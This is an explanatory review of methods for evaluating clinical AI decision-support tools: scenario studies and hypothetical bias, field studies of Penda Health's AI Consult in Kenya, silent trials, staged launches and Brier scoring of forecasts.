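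None of these four differences is statistically significant, and the first two are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if realism reduced aversion. A measure that combines several features could still reveal a trend that the separate comparisons miss. But realistic studies may also differ from unrealistic ones in their topics and products, so even a clear trend would not prove that realism reduces aversion. These results don't justify correcting a forecast by a fixed amount. To find out how much of the scepticism is about AI, a team can ask a what-if question, such as how the clinician would treat the same ranking if it came from a colleague.

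### Remedies

The second paper by Haghani and colleagues reviews 56 studies of ways to reduce hypothetical bias and concludes that the remedies often help but none works everywhere. About half of the tests had no real behaviour to compare with. In those, researchers counted a remedy as effective if it lowered the amount people said they would pay. They assumed the original amount was too high, but a lower amount is not necessarily more accurate.

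#### Asking how certain people are

After each answer, the researcher asks how sure the participant is, and may treat an uncertain yes as a no. In Champ and colleagues' study of charitable giving, people promised more than others actually gave, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only promises from people who were very certain.

Researchers have not agreed on how certain a respondent must be for a "yes" to count, and Beck and colleagues found that a badly chosen cutoff can increase the bias. Suppose ten of the twelve clinicians say they would open the letter. If seven of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, a cutoff of 8 would count 58% of the clinicians as likely to open it. If only four rate it at 9 or more, a cutoff of 9 would give 33%. Support for the forecast that clinicians will open at least half of the disputed letters would then depend on an arbitrary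 choice of cutoff. The certainty question is still worth asking, because a clinician who answers "about a 6" can then explain what would change their mind.

#### Making answers consequential

In theory, people have a reason to answer truthfully if they care about the outcome and believe their answer could affect both the decision and what they will have to pay. Researchers therefore tell participants how the results will be used. This strengthens people's belief that their answers count, but its effect on the answers varies. In a study of renewable energy by Zawojska and colleagues, people who believed they could influence policy were willing to pay more, while people who believed they would actually have to pay were willing to pay less.

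The referral team could easily create the first belief by telling clinicians that their answers will shape the screen. On its own, that might encourage clinicians to demand checks they won't carry out. Checking takes time, so the team also needs to make clinicians expect to spend some. Before the interview, it could tell them that they will later sort real old letters in a timed test. Economists call a similar announcement "real talk". But clinicians may then open more letters in the test just to be consistent with what they said, so a match between their answers and their behavior would be weaker evidence than it seems.

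#### Warning people about the bias

Economists call such a warning "cheap talk". It describes the bias, suggests why it happens and asks people to answer as if the situation were real. For the referral tool, it might read: "In studies like this, people often say they would check more than they later do, perhaps because checking takes no time or effort here. Please answer as you would on a busy workday."

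Researchers have tested warnings more than any other remedy. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a warning reduced the bias in food choices but did not remove it. Moser and colleagues compared hypothetical choices with real purchases of apples and found that most of the reductions were not statistically significant. Silva and colleagues found that a warning worked only when people considered the task easy. Tonsor and Shupp's results suggest that warnings work better on people who are unfamiliar with what they are judging, which is encouraging for studies with first-time participants.

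A warning also reveals which answer the researcher expects. If clinicians then say they would check less, they may be answering more honestly or just trying to please the researcher. The team should ask its neutral questions first, then give the warning and repeat only the question about opening the letter. It can keep both answers and later compare them with the logs to see which was closer.

#### Asking about other people

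People often give a less flattering forecast for others than for themselves. Lusk and Norwood found that shoppers said they would pay more than other people for goods with a moral appeal, such as organic beef. Menapace and Raffaelli compared hypothetical choices with purchases at a grocery store and found that asking about other people reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The referral interview includes the question "What do you think Dr Osei would do next?", and the team could add "Out of ten colleagues, how many would open this letter?" If a clinician says they would open it but expects only four of the ten to do the same, four in ten may be the better forecast for the clinic.

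There is some evidence against relying on this question alone. Hayes and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers were more consistent with real decisions when the scenario put the participant in the role of the person acting instead of an observer.

#### Giving people time, or a real case

Some remedies suit only certain kinds of decisions. Health economists have given people a night to think before answering, which in some studies reduced the amount they said they would pay by up to about 40%. That makes sense for a purchase that people would also think over in real life. A clinician at the referral screen has less than a minute, so a night to think would make the imagined decision less like the real one.

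A more promising approach for the clinic is to base the hypothetical choice on something the participant has really done. Chiu and Guevara tried this when estimating, from commuters' choices between ways of travelling, how much they would pay to save time. Ordinary scenarios gave estimates that were too low, but scenarios based on a trip each person had actually made gave estimates statistically indistinguishable from those in real travel data. The referral team could take a letter that the clinician sorted last week, ask what they looked at before deciding, and only then add the tool's ranking. The clinician would then have to imagine only the tool, because the patient, the letter and the time of day would be real.

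## What do observational field studies of decision support find?

Even when a scenario uses a real letter, the clinician has to imagine the tool. In an observational field study, people use the real tool in their ordinary work, and researchers don't decide who gets which version. Researchers can count how often people act on the tool's advice, which participants in a scenario study can only predict. But it is harder to tell what people would have done without the tool.

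### How researchers observe a tool in use

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes from a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's advice to the clinician. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically.

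Penda's staff and outside researchers have studied the tool in several ways:

| Method | At Penda | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Staff followed clinicians through ordinary visits | Delays, interruptions and steps that people forget to mention | What the clinician is thinking |
| Workplace interviews | Researchers asked clinicians when and why they used the tool | Reasons for using or ignoring it | Habits that people don't notice |
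| System logs | The software recorded each use of the tool | How often people do something, over thousands of visits | Why they did it, and anything they did outside the software |
| Review of records | Physicians judged the notes from past visits | Whether the advice and the decisions were good | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Repeated measurement | Penda tracked the same clinicians from January to April 2025 | Learning and falling attention | Which of several changes caused a trend |

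These methods work best together. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the first version using logs from 258,106 visits, along with interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. The logs showed that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that clinicians increasingly chose a one-paragraph summary over a longer report. In interviews, clinicians explained that they preferred the summary because it saved time.

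In seven of the sessions, researchers and the tool's users mapped each step of a consultation together. The first decision was whether to ask for advice, and clinicians often didn't ask when a case seemed familiar. This is a weakness in any tool that gives advice only on request, because people won't ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed. The second version of AI Consult therefore checks every visit.

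### Did AI Consult reduce errors?

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the second version in 15 of the clinics. This version shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate problem, and a red pop-up alert for a serious one. Clinicians can ignore the yellow bell. They have to acknowledge the red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

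Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool, so this part of the study is an experiment within ordinary work and not an observational study. The 57 clinicians with the tool and the 49 without it handled almost 40,000 visits between them. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The main results cover March and April 2025, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

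| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The error rates can be calculated from two published figures. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, which lowered the treatment error rate by 7.2 percentage points (1/13.9). This was a relative reduction of 12.7%, so the rate without the tool was about 57% (7.2/0.127).

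All four reductions in the main period were statistically significant, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). The physicians judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in what the clinicians recorded.

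In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients could not be reached or did not respond. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to value the later work by other teams.

### The alerts that clinicians left unresolved

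In the observational part of the study, Penda examined what clinicians did with the alerts by tracking the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last check of some part of the notes still produced a red alert. It could calculate this for both groups because the software also checked the notes of clinicians without the tool and recorded the alerts without showing them.

At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were changing very little. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, Penda would have seen only that clinicians with the tool finished more than 60% of visits without a red alert, and might have credited the tool for that.

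A clinician who leaves a visit in red may not have seen the alert, may not have read it or may disagree with it, and Penda could not determine which from the logs alone. It learned part of the reason by shadowing clinicians. Advice often arrived late because so many clinicians were using the software at once that it had slowed down, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was too late for a warning about the prescription.

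From March, Penda also tried to change clinicians' habits. A respected colleague at each clinic gave advice on using the tool, and training sessions included real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers tracked how clinicians responded to alerts, offered individual coaching, and praised those who used the tool well. They also told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

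Clinicians had clearly begun to respond to the alerts, since the two groups worked in the same clinics at the same time. The reason is much less clear, because faster software, better-chosen alerts, coaching and praise all arrived within a few weeks, while clinicians were also gaining experience. Korom and colleagues note that the tool reduced treatment errors more after the coaching began, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap (−3% to 11% in the first month and 7% to 18% afterwards). To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have needed to give two groups the same tool and coach only one. The error reductions in the table therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

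Software logs do not always show whether a clinician saw a warning. In the first month, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen at that time, and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so Penda's reviewers could not establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

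### Follow-up studies from 2026

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult without added incentives in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians probably still remembered their coaching.

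Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Physicians again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

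The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to red alerts. Reviewers examined 1,000 alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Sivaraman and colleagues objected that measures of reliance ignore partial responses. Here, counting advice only as accepted or rejected would have misdescribed more than half of the cases. The reviewers judged 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, so they must have objected to many of the partial ones too.

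*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for the first version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for advice. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (8%), and clinicians followed 58% of these at least partly. But when the advice could have reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes, it reduced that risk only 22% of the time.

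Clinicians' tendency to leave their notes unchanged may explain why they seemed to prefer bad advice. When the team audited the cases it had classed as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing could therefore be counted as following harmful advice in one visit and ignoring good advice in the next. In their simulation, Mastrianni and colleagues similarly found that most apparent over-reliance came from people who had already chosen the wrong answer.

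The review also covered only the longest form of advice. According to logs analysed by Obong'o and colleagues, clinicians chose this form in about a tenth of the visits in which they used the tool in those months. One clinician said it was best for learning and for complex cases. Clinicians who wanted a quick answer may have acted on the short summary more often.

### Earlier deployments

Researchers studying older tools had already found that an accurate system can work badly in a real workplace. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used AI to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. The system did not grade about a fifth of the photographs, often because the room was not dark enough, and slow internet connections kept patients waiting.

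*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on three departments of a large American hospital, where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and determine bone age. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' own judgments without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only one department regularly used the results in its final judgments. Its radiologists had developed ways of comparing them with their own reading of the image.

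In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Researchers can plant errors in a simulated tool, but planting them in a tool used on real reports of child abuse would be unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how people handle errors when the stakes are real.

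Kawakami and colleagues (2022) offer a possible explanation in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They observed and interviewed workers and found that the workers drew on knowledge about families that the score did not include. Pressure from the agency also affected how much the workers relied on the score.

### Interruptions, time pressure and workarounds

A correct warning can come at the wrong moment. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and felt uncomfortable taking them back. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next. Early versions also showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick solved this.

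Responding to alerts also takes time. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool checked the notes many times. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The clinicians may have become quicker, or the two studies may have measured visit length differently. Three extra minutes would matter at a busy clinic. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

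Under time pressure, people look for the quickest acceptable way to use a tool. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues visited a Japanese advertising company and interviewed 12 of its designers. Each designer typically completes about nine advertisements a day. The company requires them to use a tool that predicts how well an advertisement will perform, and a new design normally has to score higher than the best advertisement already running for the same project.

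Several designers doubted that a higher score meant a better advertisement, but they stopped improving a design once it passed the threshold. One said the real reason for stopping was lack of time. When a design fell short, designers made small changes until it passed, and ten of the 12 complained about having to do this. One admitted to using "non-essential strategies" to win when time was short. The company's rules require these designers to use the score, so they rely on it whether or not they trust it.

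Something similar could happen at Penda, where a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. A fall in visits left in red is therefore weaker evidence of better care than it appears. The physicians' ratings are a useful second check, but they are based on the same notes.

### Colleagues and responsibility

A tool can also change how often people talk to each other. Thirteen of the staff Obong’o and colleagues interviewed said AI Consult reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions. One explained that clinicians used to walk from room to room to consult a colleague. A designer in the study by Ogawa and colleagues reported no longer needing to ask others about a picture.

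Asking the tool is faster than asking a colleague, but it may remove a useful check. A colleague might know that a medicine is out of stock or remember the patient's last visit. Beginners may also lose a way to learn. One experienced designer said that with feedback only from AI, "I don't feel like I'm growing". In the Penda interviews, however, eight staff members described AI Consult as useful for learning. The difference may arise because AI Consult gives reasons, while the advertising tool gives only a number.

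Designers can also cite the score when colleagues question their work, for example by telling the sales team that they chose an image because it had a winning score. One designer felt "backed up" by the AI but added that it did not take full responsibility. Another worried about designers who can't explain their choices. Before deployment, first-time participants may not think to mention this use of the score unless an interviewer asks, because they have never had to defend a decision by citing the tool.

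### Trust, learning and attention over time

People who use a tool repeatedly can compare its predictions with what happens. In *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber, tried a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the estimates, so the study was not purely observational, but the drivers' income was real.

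Drivers' trust depended on how accurate the estimates seemed. Showing a range of possible earnings increased trust, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust by making the uncertainty visible. More detailed estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little.

The designers' trust also changed with experience, rising when a high-scoring advertisement did well and falling when one did badly. One designer at first tried to beat the required score by as much as possible, but decided after seeing how the advertisements performed that just passing was enough. Another lost all trust after a picture of the Earth exploding received a high score in a project aimed at women, but still has to use the tool. Scenario writers are unlikely to have thought of that example.

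Clinicians at Penda appear to have learned from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of some part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool were therefore avoiding some problems before it flagged them, although part of this may again be learning what to write. The study did not test whether the habit would last if Penda removed the tool.

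Most clinicians left fewer visits in red as the weeks passed, but among those who ignored the most alerts, the rate of such visits began to rise again towards the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. An average across all clinicians would have hidden this group, whose patients benefit least from the alerts.

Attention may fade further. Njeri says she finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong. She still likes having the tool, but someone who finds about half of its messages unhelpful may eventually stop reading them closely. An eleven-week study is too short to show whether that happens over a year.

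### The limits of observation

People may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Penda's programme included monitoring, and managers told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved. If managers stop doing this, clinicians may start leaving more alerts unresolved again. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using old records, as in the review of visits from 2024, but then they can't ask clinicians what they were thinking.

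Interviews at work have a similar weakness. Some of the researchers in the advertising study worked for the parent company, which had developed the tool, and a manager chose the designers who took part. The designers may have felt pressure to be positive, so their criticisms of the tool are more convincing than their praise.

Most field studies cover a few organisations that were willing to let researchers in. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already tried a simpler form of decision support, so its clinicians were better prepared than most. Even within Penda's network, use of the tool's first version in September 2024 ranged from 41% of visits at one clinic to 81% at another. A researcher who visited only one of these clinics could have reported that the tool was doing poorly or very well, depending on the clinic.

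Researchers also struggle to isolate a tool's effect when people choose when to use it. Suppose clinicians make errors in 20% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. They ask for advice only in hard cases, and the advice reduces their error rate in those cases to 30%. Visits with the tool then have a higher error rate than visits without it (30% against 20%), even though the tool prevented a quarter of the errors in hard cases. Random assignment solves this problem, so Penda's comparison of clinician groups is better evidence about errors than its usage logs.

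Researchers can easily miss tools that fail early, because a hospital that switches off a tool after two weeks has little reason to invite them, and its staff may not write down what went wrong. Lesiawan and colleagues encountered this problem at Waitematā. Published field studies therefore probably make decision support look easier to introduce than it is.

Finally, the findings come late. The two studies of the first version of AI Consult appeared in February and March 2026, more than a year after Penda replaced it. The 2026 trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and much stronger models are now available. Results about slow software or badly timed alerts may stay useful longer than results about the quality of the advice, because a better model can still give its advice too late.

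By the time researchers can observe a tool, the organisation has usually chosen a supplier and decided what the tool is for. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* quotes Beede's recommendation to study a system in real clinics before deploying it widely. Penda partly did this by giving the second version to only half its clinicians, and discovered the slow responses while the other half were still working without the tool.

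## How do scenarios and field observation compare, and how can they be combined?

An interviewer could have asked Penda's clinicians beforehand what they would do if advice arrived late, but only after thinking of that problem. Observers don't have to think of a problem in advance, but they have to wait for it to happen. The two methods also differ in other ways:

| | Scenario study | Observational field study |
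|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What do people expect, want and fear? | What do people do with the tool? |
| Timing | Before anyone builds the tool | After launch, often after the organisation has signed a contract |
| Cost | A few weeks of interviews | A working tool and months of access, and mistakes can harm people |
| Control over conditions | High, because researchers can change one feature at a time | Low, because software, staffing and training may all change together |
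| Rare or dangerous events | Researchers can describe any event | The event may never occur, or may be too harmful to allow |
| Access to reasons | Good, but the reasons are for imagined actions | Poor from logs alone, better with interviews |
| Access to behaviour | Stated intentions, unless participants do a task | Direct, as far as someone records it |
| Typical error | Mistaking good intentions for later behaviour | Crediting or blaming the tool for the effect of something else |

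### Matched pairs

The best test of a scenario study would be to question people about a tool before launch and then observe the same people using it. Such tests are rare, and the closest examples are incomplete.

In 2025, clinics in the English Midlands piloted an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. It is not strictly decision support, because it writes notes instead of giving advice. For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians and secretaries before the pilot and again about a month after it began, and observed 16 hours of clinics.

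One expectation from before the pilot held up well. Several doctors had said their notes needed enough detail to protect them in a legal dispute, and several of the same doctors later valued the scribe for capturing that detail. Clinicians' confidence that they could work with new software was less predictive. Some had trouble with functions such as letter generation, and a few stopped using the scribe. One GP complained that it took five minutes to read what had happened at a patient's last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

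Clinicians also began to say their findings and reasoning aloud so that the scribe software would record them. One GP described talking "as if there was a ghost in the room". Some thought this made their reasoning clearer, while others found it disruptive. Cresswell and colleagues list this change among the unintended consequences.

Someone can be good with new software and still abandon a poor product, so it would be unfair to call the clinicians' confidence a failed forecast. To test the clinicians' foresight, the interviewers would have needed to ask them a more specific question, such as whether they would still be using the scribe after a month.

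The study of eye screening in Thailand offers another partial comparison. According to Beede and colleagues, nurses hoped that the AI would help them learn to assess photographs and would back up their readings when doctors doubted them. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Beede, the lead researcher, reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the system could help nurses identify a positive result confidently and immediately, which led to quicker referrals. This fits the nurses' hope for support, but doesn't show that doctors took them more seriously.

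Much of the trouble came from photographs the system could not grade. The original rules sent every patient with such a photograph to an eye specialist, which could mean another day off work. After seeing this in the clinics, the researchers changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the photograph and the patient's records first. A scenario might have exposed the problem earlier if its writers had thought to include a what-if branch in which the AI gives no result.

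Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, came closer to the right design. They studied an AI tool that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, and held 11 interviews with staff at five hospitals before launch and 23 after it. Six people took part in both rounds. But the paper reports the two rounds together by theme, so readers can't compare what people expected with what they experienced. One radiographer warned that "you might see a spike in number of CT referrals". If the radiographer said this before launch, it was a forecast that could have been checked against the hospital's records.

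None of these three studies describes using written scenarios with what-if branches or reports probabilities that could be scored, so they give only indirect evidence about scenario studies.

One reason for the shortage is that researchers usually study either expectations or use. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* reports interviews with doctors who had used such a program in routine practice, and notes that much earlier research examined acceptance of AI in hypothetical settings. Many products also lack good follow-up. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Hospitals may have observed some of the others informally,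 but these observations rarely reach other researchers.

Failed projects are likely to be missing here too. Two hospitals withdrew from the chest X-ray study before launch. Stavropoulou and colleagues had ethics approval only for sites that used the tool, so they could not ask these hospitals why they withdrew.

Without more pairs of scenario and field studies, nobody can say whether forecasts from scenario studies of decision support are right 80% of the time or 50%, or which questions they answer best. The evidence on hypothetical bias gives good reason to distrust stated rates of behaviour, but it comes from other kinds of decisions and doesn't show how a hospital could correct those rates for a new tool.

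Pairing unrelated studies does not make up for this. The American physicians who discussed an imaginary prescribing tool feared that they would default to its decisions, whereas clinicians at Penda at first left many red alerts unresolved. This does not show that the physicians were wrong, because the tools, professions, countries and workloads all differed, and any of these could explain the contrast.

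### A staged sequence

A hospital does not have to choose one method. It can start with the cheapest one that can answer each question, and put patients at risk only when the remaining questions require it. Here is a possible sequence for the invented referral tool:

| Stage | Question it settles | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Is there a decision the tool could improve, and what might go wrong? | Clinicians can't name a decision that a ranking would help with, or safety depends on checks they will have no time to make |
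| Simulation | Do clinicians catch planted errors at a realistic pace? | They miss more urgent letters with the tool than without it |
| Silent trial | Does the tool work on this clinic's current letters? | It ranks more urgent letters as routine than clinicians do now |
| Limited launch | Is the tool safe and usable when decisions are real? | Clinicians accept dangerous rankings that only a second reader catches |
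| Observation | Do safe use and benefits last? | Checking falls below the level needed for safety, or urgent patients wait as long as before |

Stopping can mean fixing the tool and repeating the stage, or cancelling the project. The hospital should set the exact limits before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will be tempted to excuse its flaws.

Clinicians' enthusiasm is not enough for a tool to pass the simulation stage, because they can like a tool and still miss its errors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried a tool on written cases, which is encouraging only for acceptance.

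#### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the tool runs on new cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. This can reveal problems that tests on old data miss, without affecting anyone's care.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, the model labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked.

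The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the new patients, who were younger and more often had blockages on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

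No interview could have uncovered this fault, because clinicians might have said exactly how they would use the model's predictions without knowing that the predictions had become worthless. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence about how AI performs as a major gap in knowledge.

A silent trial can also measure how often data are missing, how long the tool takes to respond and how many alerts it would produce, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends. The trial may need to run for months to capture changes in patients and staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions.

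A silent trial can't show how people respond to the output. At the referral clinic, it would show how often the tool's output differs from the judgments of clinicians who read letters as they do now. Once the tool is live, clinicians will read a two-line summary first, which may change their judgments and how often the output differs from them.

The team can still use the results to update its forecasts. Suppose the tool ranks 1 in 10 urgent letters as routine instead of the expected 1 in 20, and the hospital accepts that error rate. The tool would then misrank about four of the 40 urgent letters in a month, and the chance that someone reports at least one of them would rise from 0.31 to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.52. The team should keep both the old and new forecasts so that it can compare their scores and see how much the silent trial helped.

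#### Limited launch and observation

In a limited launch, a small group uses the tool for real decisions. DECIDE-AI, developed with 151 experts from 18 countries, is a checklist for reporting this kind of study. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that even thorough testing beforehand will not reliably reveal every problem people have with a tool in live care. The checklist therefore covers how people use the tool and how their performance changes with experience, as well as the tool's accuracy and safety.

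The experts considered an item on users' trust but left it out because there is no commonly accepted measure of trust in clinical AI. DECIDE-AI also does not require a comparison group, since small early studies can rarely prove that a tool improves care. It covers what researchers should report, so a badly designed study could still complete every item.

A second reader can protect patients during a limited launch. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai study of 7,651 patients, regional specialists checked every photograph the AI assessed. The referral clinic could ask another cardiologist to read every letter marked "routine" in the first month. But clinicians who know about the second reader may check less carefully, so the hospital needs to keep observing them after the extra reading stops.

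A limited launch can also reveal ordinary obstacles. *Bridging the Gap* describes a pilot in a Canadian emergency department where the AI could not exchange data properly with other systems. Staff had to print its output and hand it to physicians, but they did not always do so. If the hospital had looked only at physicians' decisions, it might have concluded that they distrusted the AI's advice, when some of that advice had not reached them.

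The hospital should also agree in advance on what counts as harm, because a rule to stop the project over harmful advice is of little use if one review panel would apply it and another would not. Korom and colleagues report that in an early safety audit of the first version of AI Consult, Penda's quality team rated the advice in 99 visits and found none of it unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues later found harmful recommendations in 8% of the visits they reviewed. If 8% had also been the true rate in the audit, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 visits would have been about 0.03%, so the two reviews probably covered different kinds of cases or used different standards.

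After the wider launch, researchers can observe whether people keep checking the output, but scenarios remain useful. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, a plan for evaluating AI in English hospitals, includes a short vignette for patients who did not know that AI was part of their care. The referral team could also use scenarios to ask experienced users about a failure that has not happened yet.

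The stages can overlap. A silent trial needs few clinicians, so it can run alongside the simulation, and the team can then repeat the simulation with errors the tool actually made in the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a different six-stage path, with three stages of testing the model before a separate study of how people work with the tool. By then the basic design may be hard to change, which is a good reason to begin with scenarios.

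### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to an event, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose the team's three forecasts for the referral tool turned out as follows:

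| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians open the letter in at least half of disagreements | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| Seniors overrule a larger share of disagreements than juniors | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Someone reports a wrong "routine" ranking in the first month | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The team's score is (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.297. This is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about the clinic would have scored by always forecasting 0.5.

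With this score, the team minimizes its expected error by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes an event is 80% likely, its expected error is 0.16 if it says 0.8, 0.20 if it says 1 to sound confident, and 0.25 if it says 0.5 to be safe.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge the team or its method. If clinicians had opened the letter in 51% of disagreements instead of 49%, the first forecast would have been right and the score would have been 0.097. Even if all three probabilities had been exactly right and the events were independent, the team would have had about a 30% chance of scoring worse than 0.25. Under the same assumptions, the team would need roughly 40 forecasts like these to have a 95% chance of beating someone who always says 0.5.

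Those 40 forecasts should come from many tools and clinics. A staff shortage at one hospital could spoil every forecast about its tool, so 40 forecasts from one launch would contain much less information than they seem to.

Always saying 0.5 is also too easy to beat. To learn whether interviews help, the team needs to compare its forecasts with those of someone who knows the clinic but has not seen the interviews. Suppose the head of the clinic had said 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The error of those forecasts would have been 0.15, about half the team's. If this happened repeatedly, hospitals could stop using interviews to forecast, although they might still use them to improve the design.

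A useful record would contain:

- the exact wording, date and probability of each forecast
- the version of the tool and the conditions assumed, such as how many sessions will be rushed
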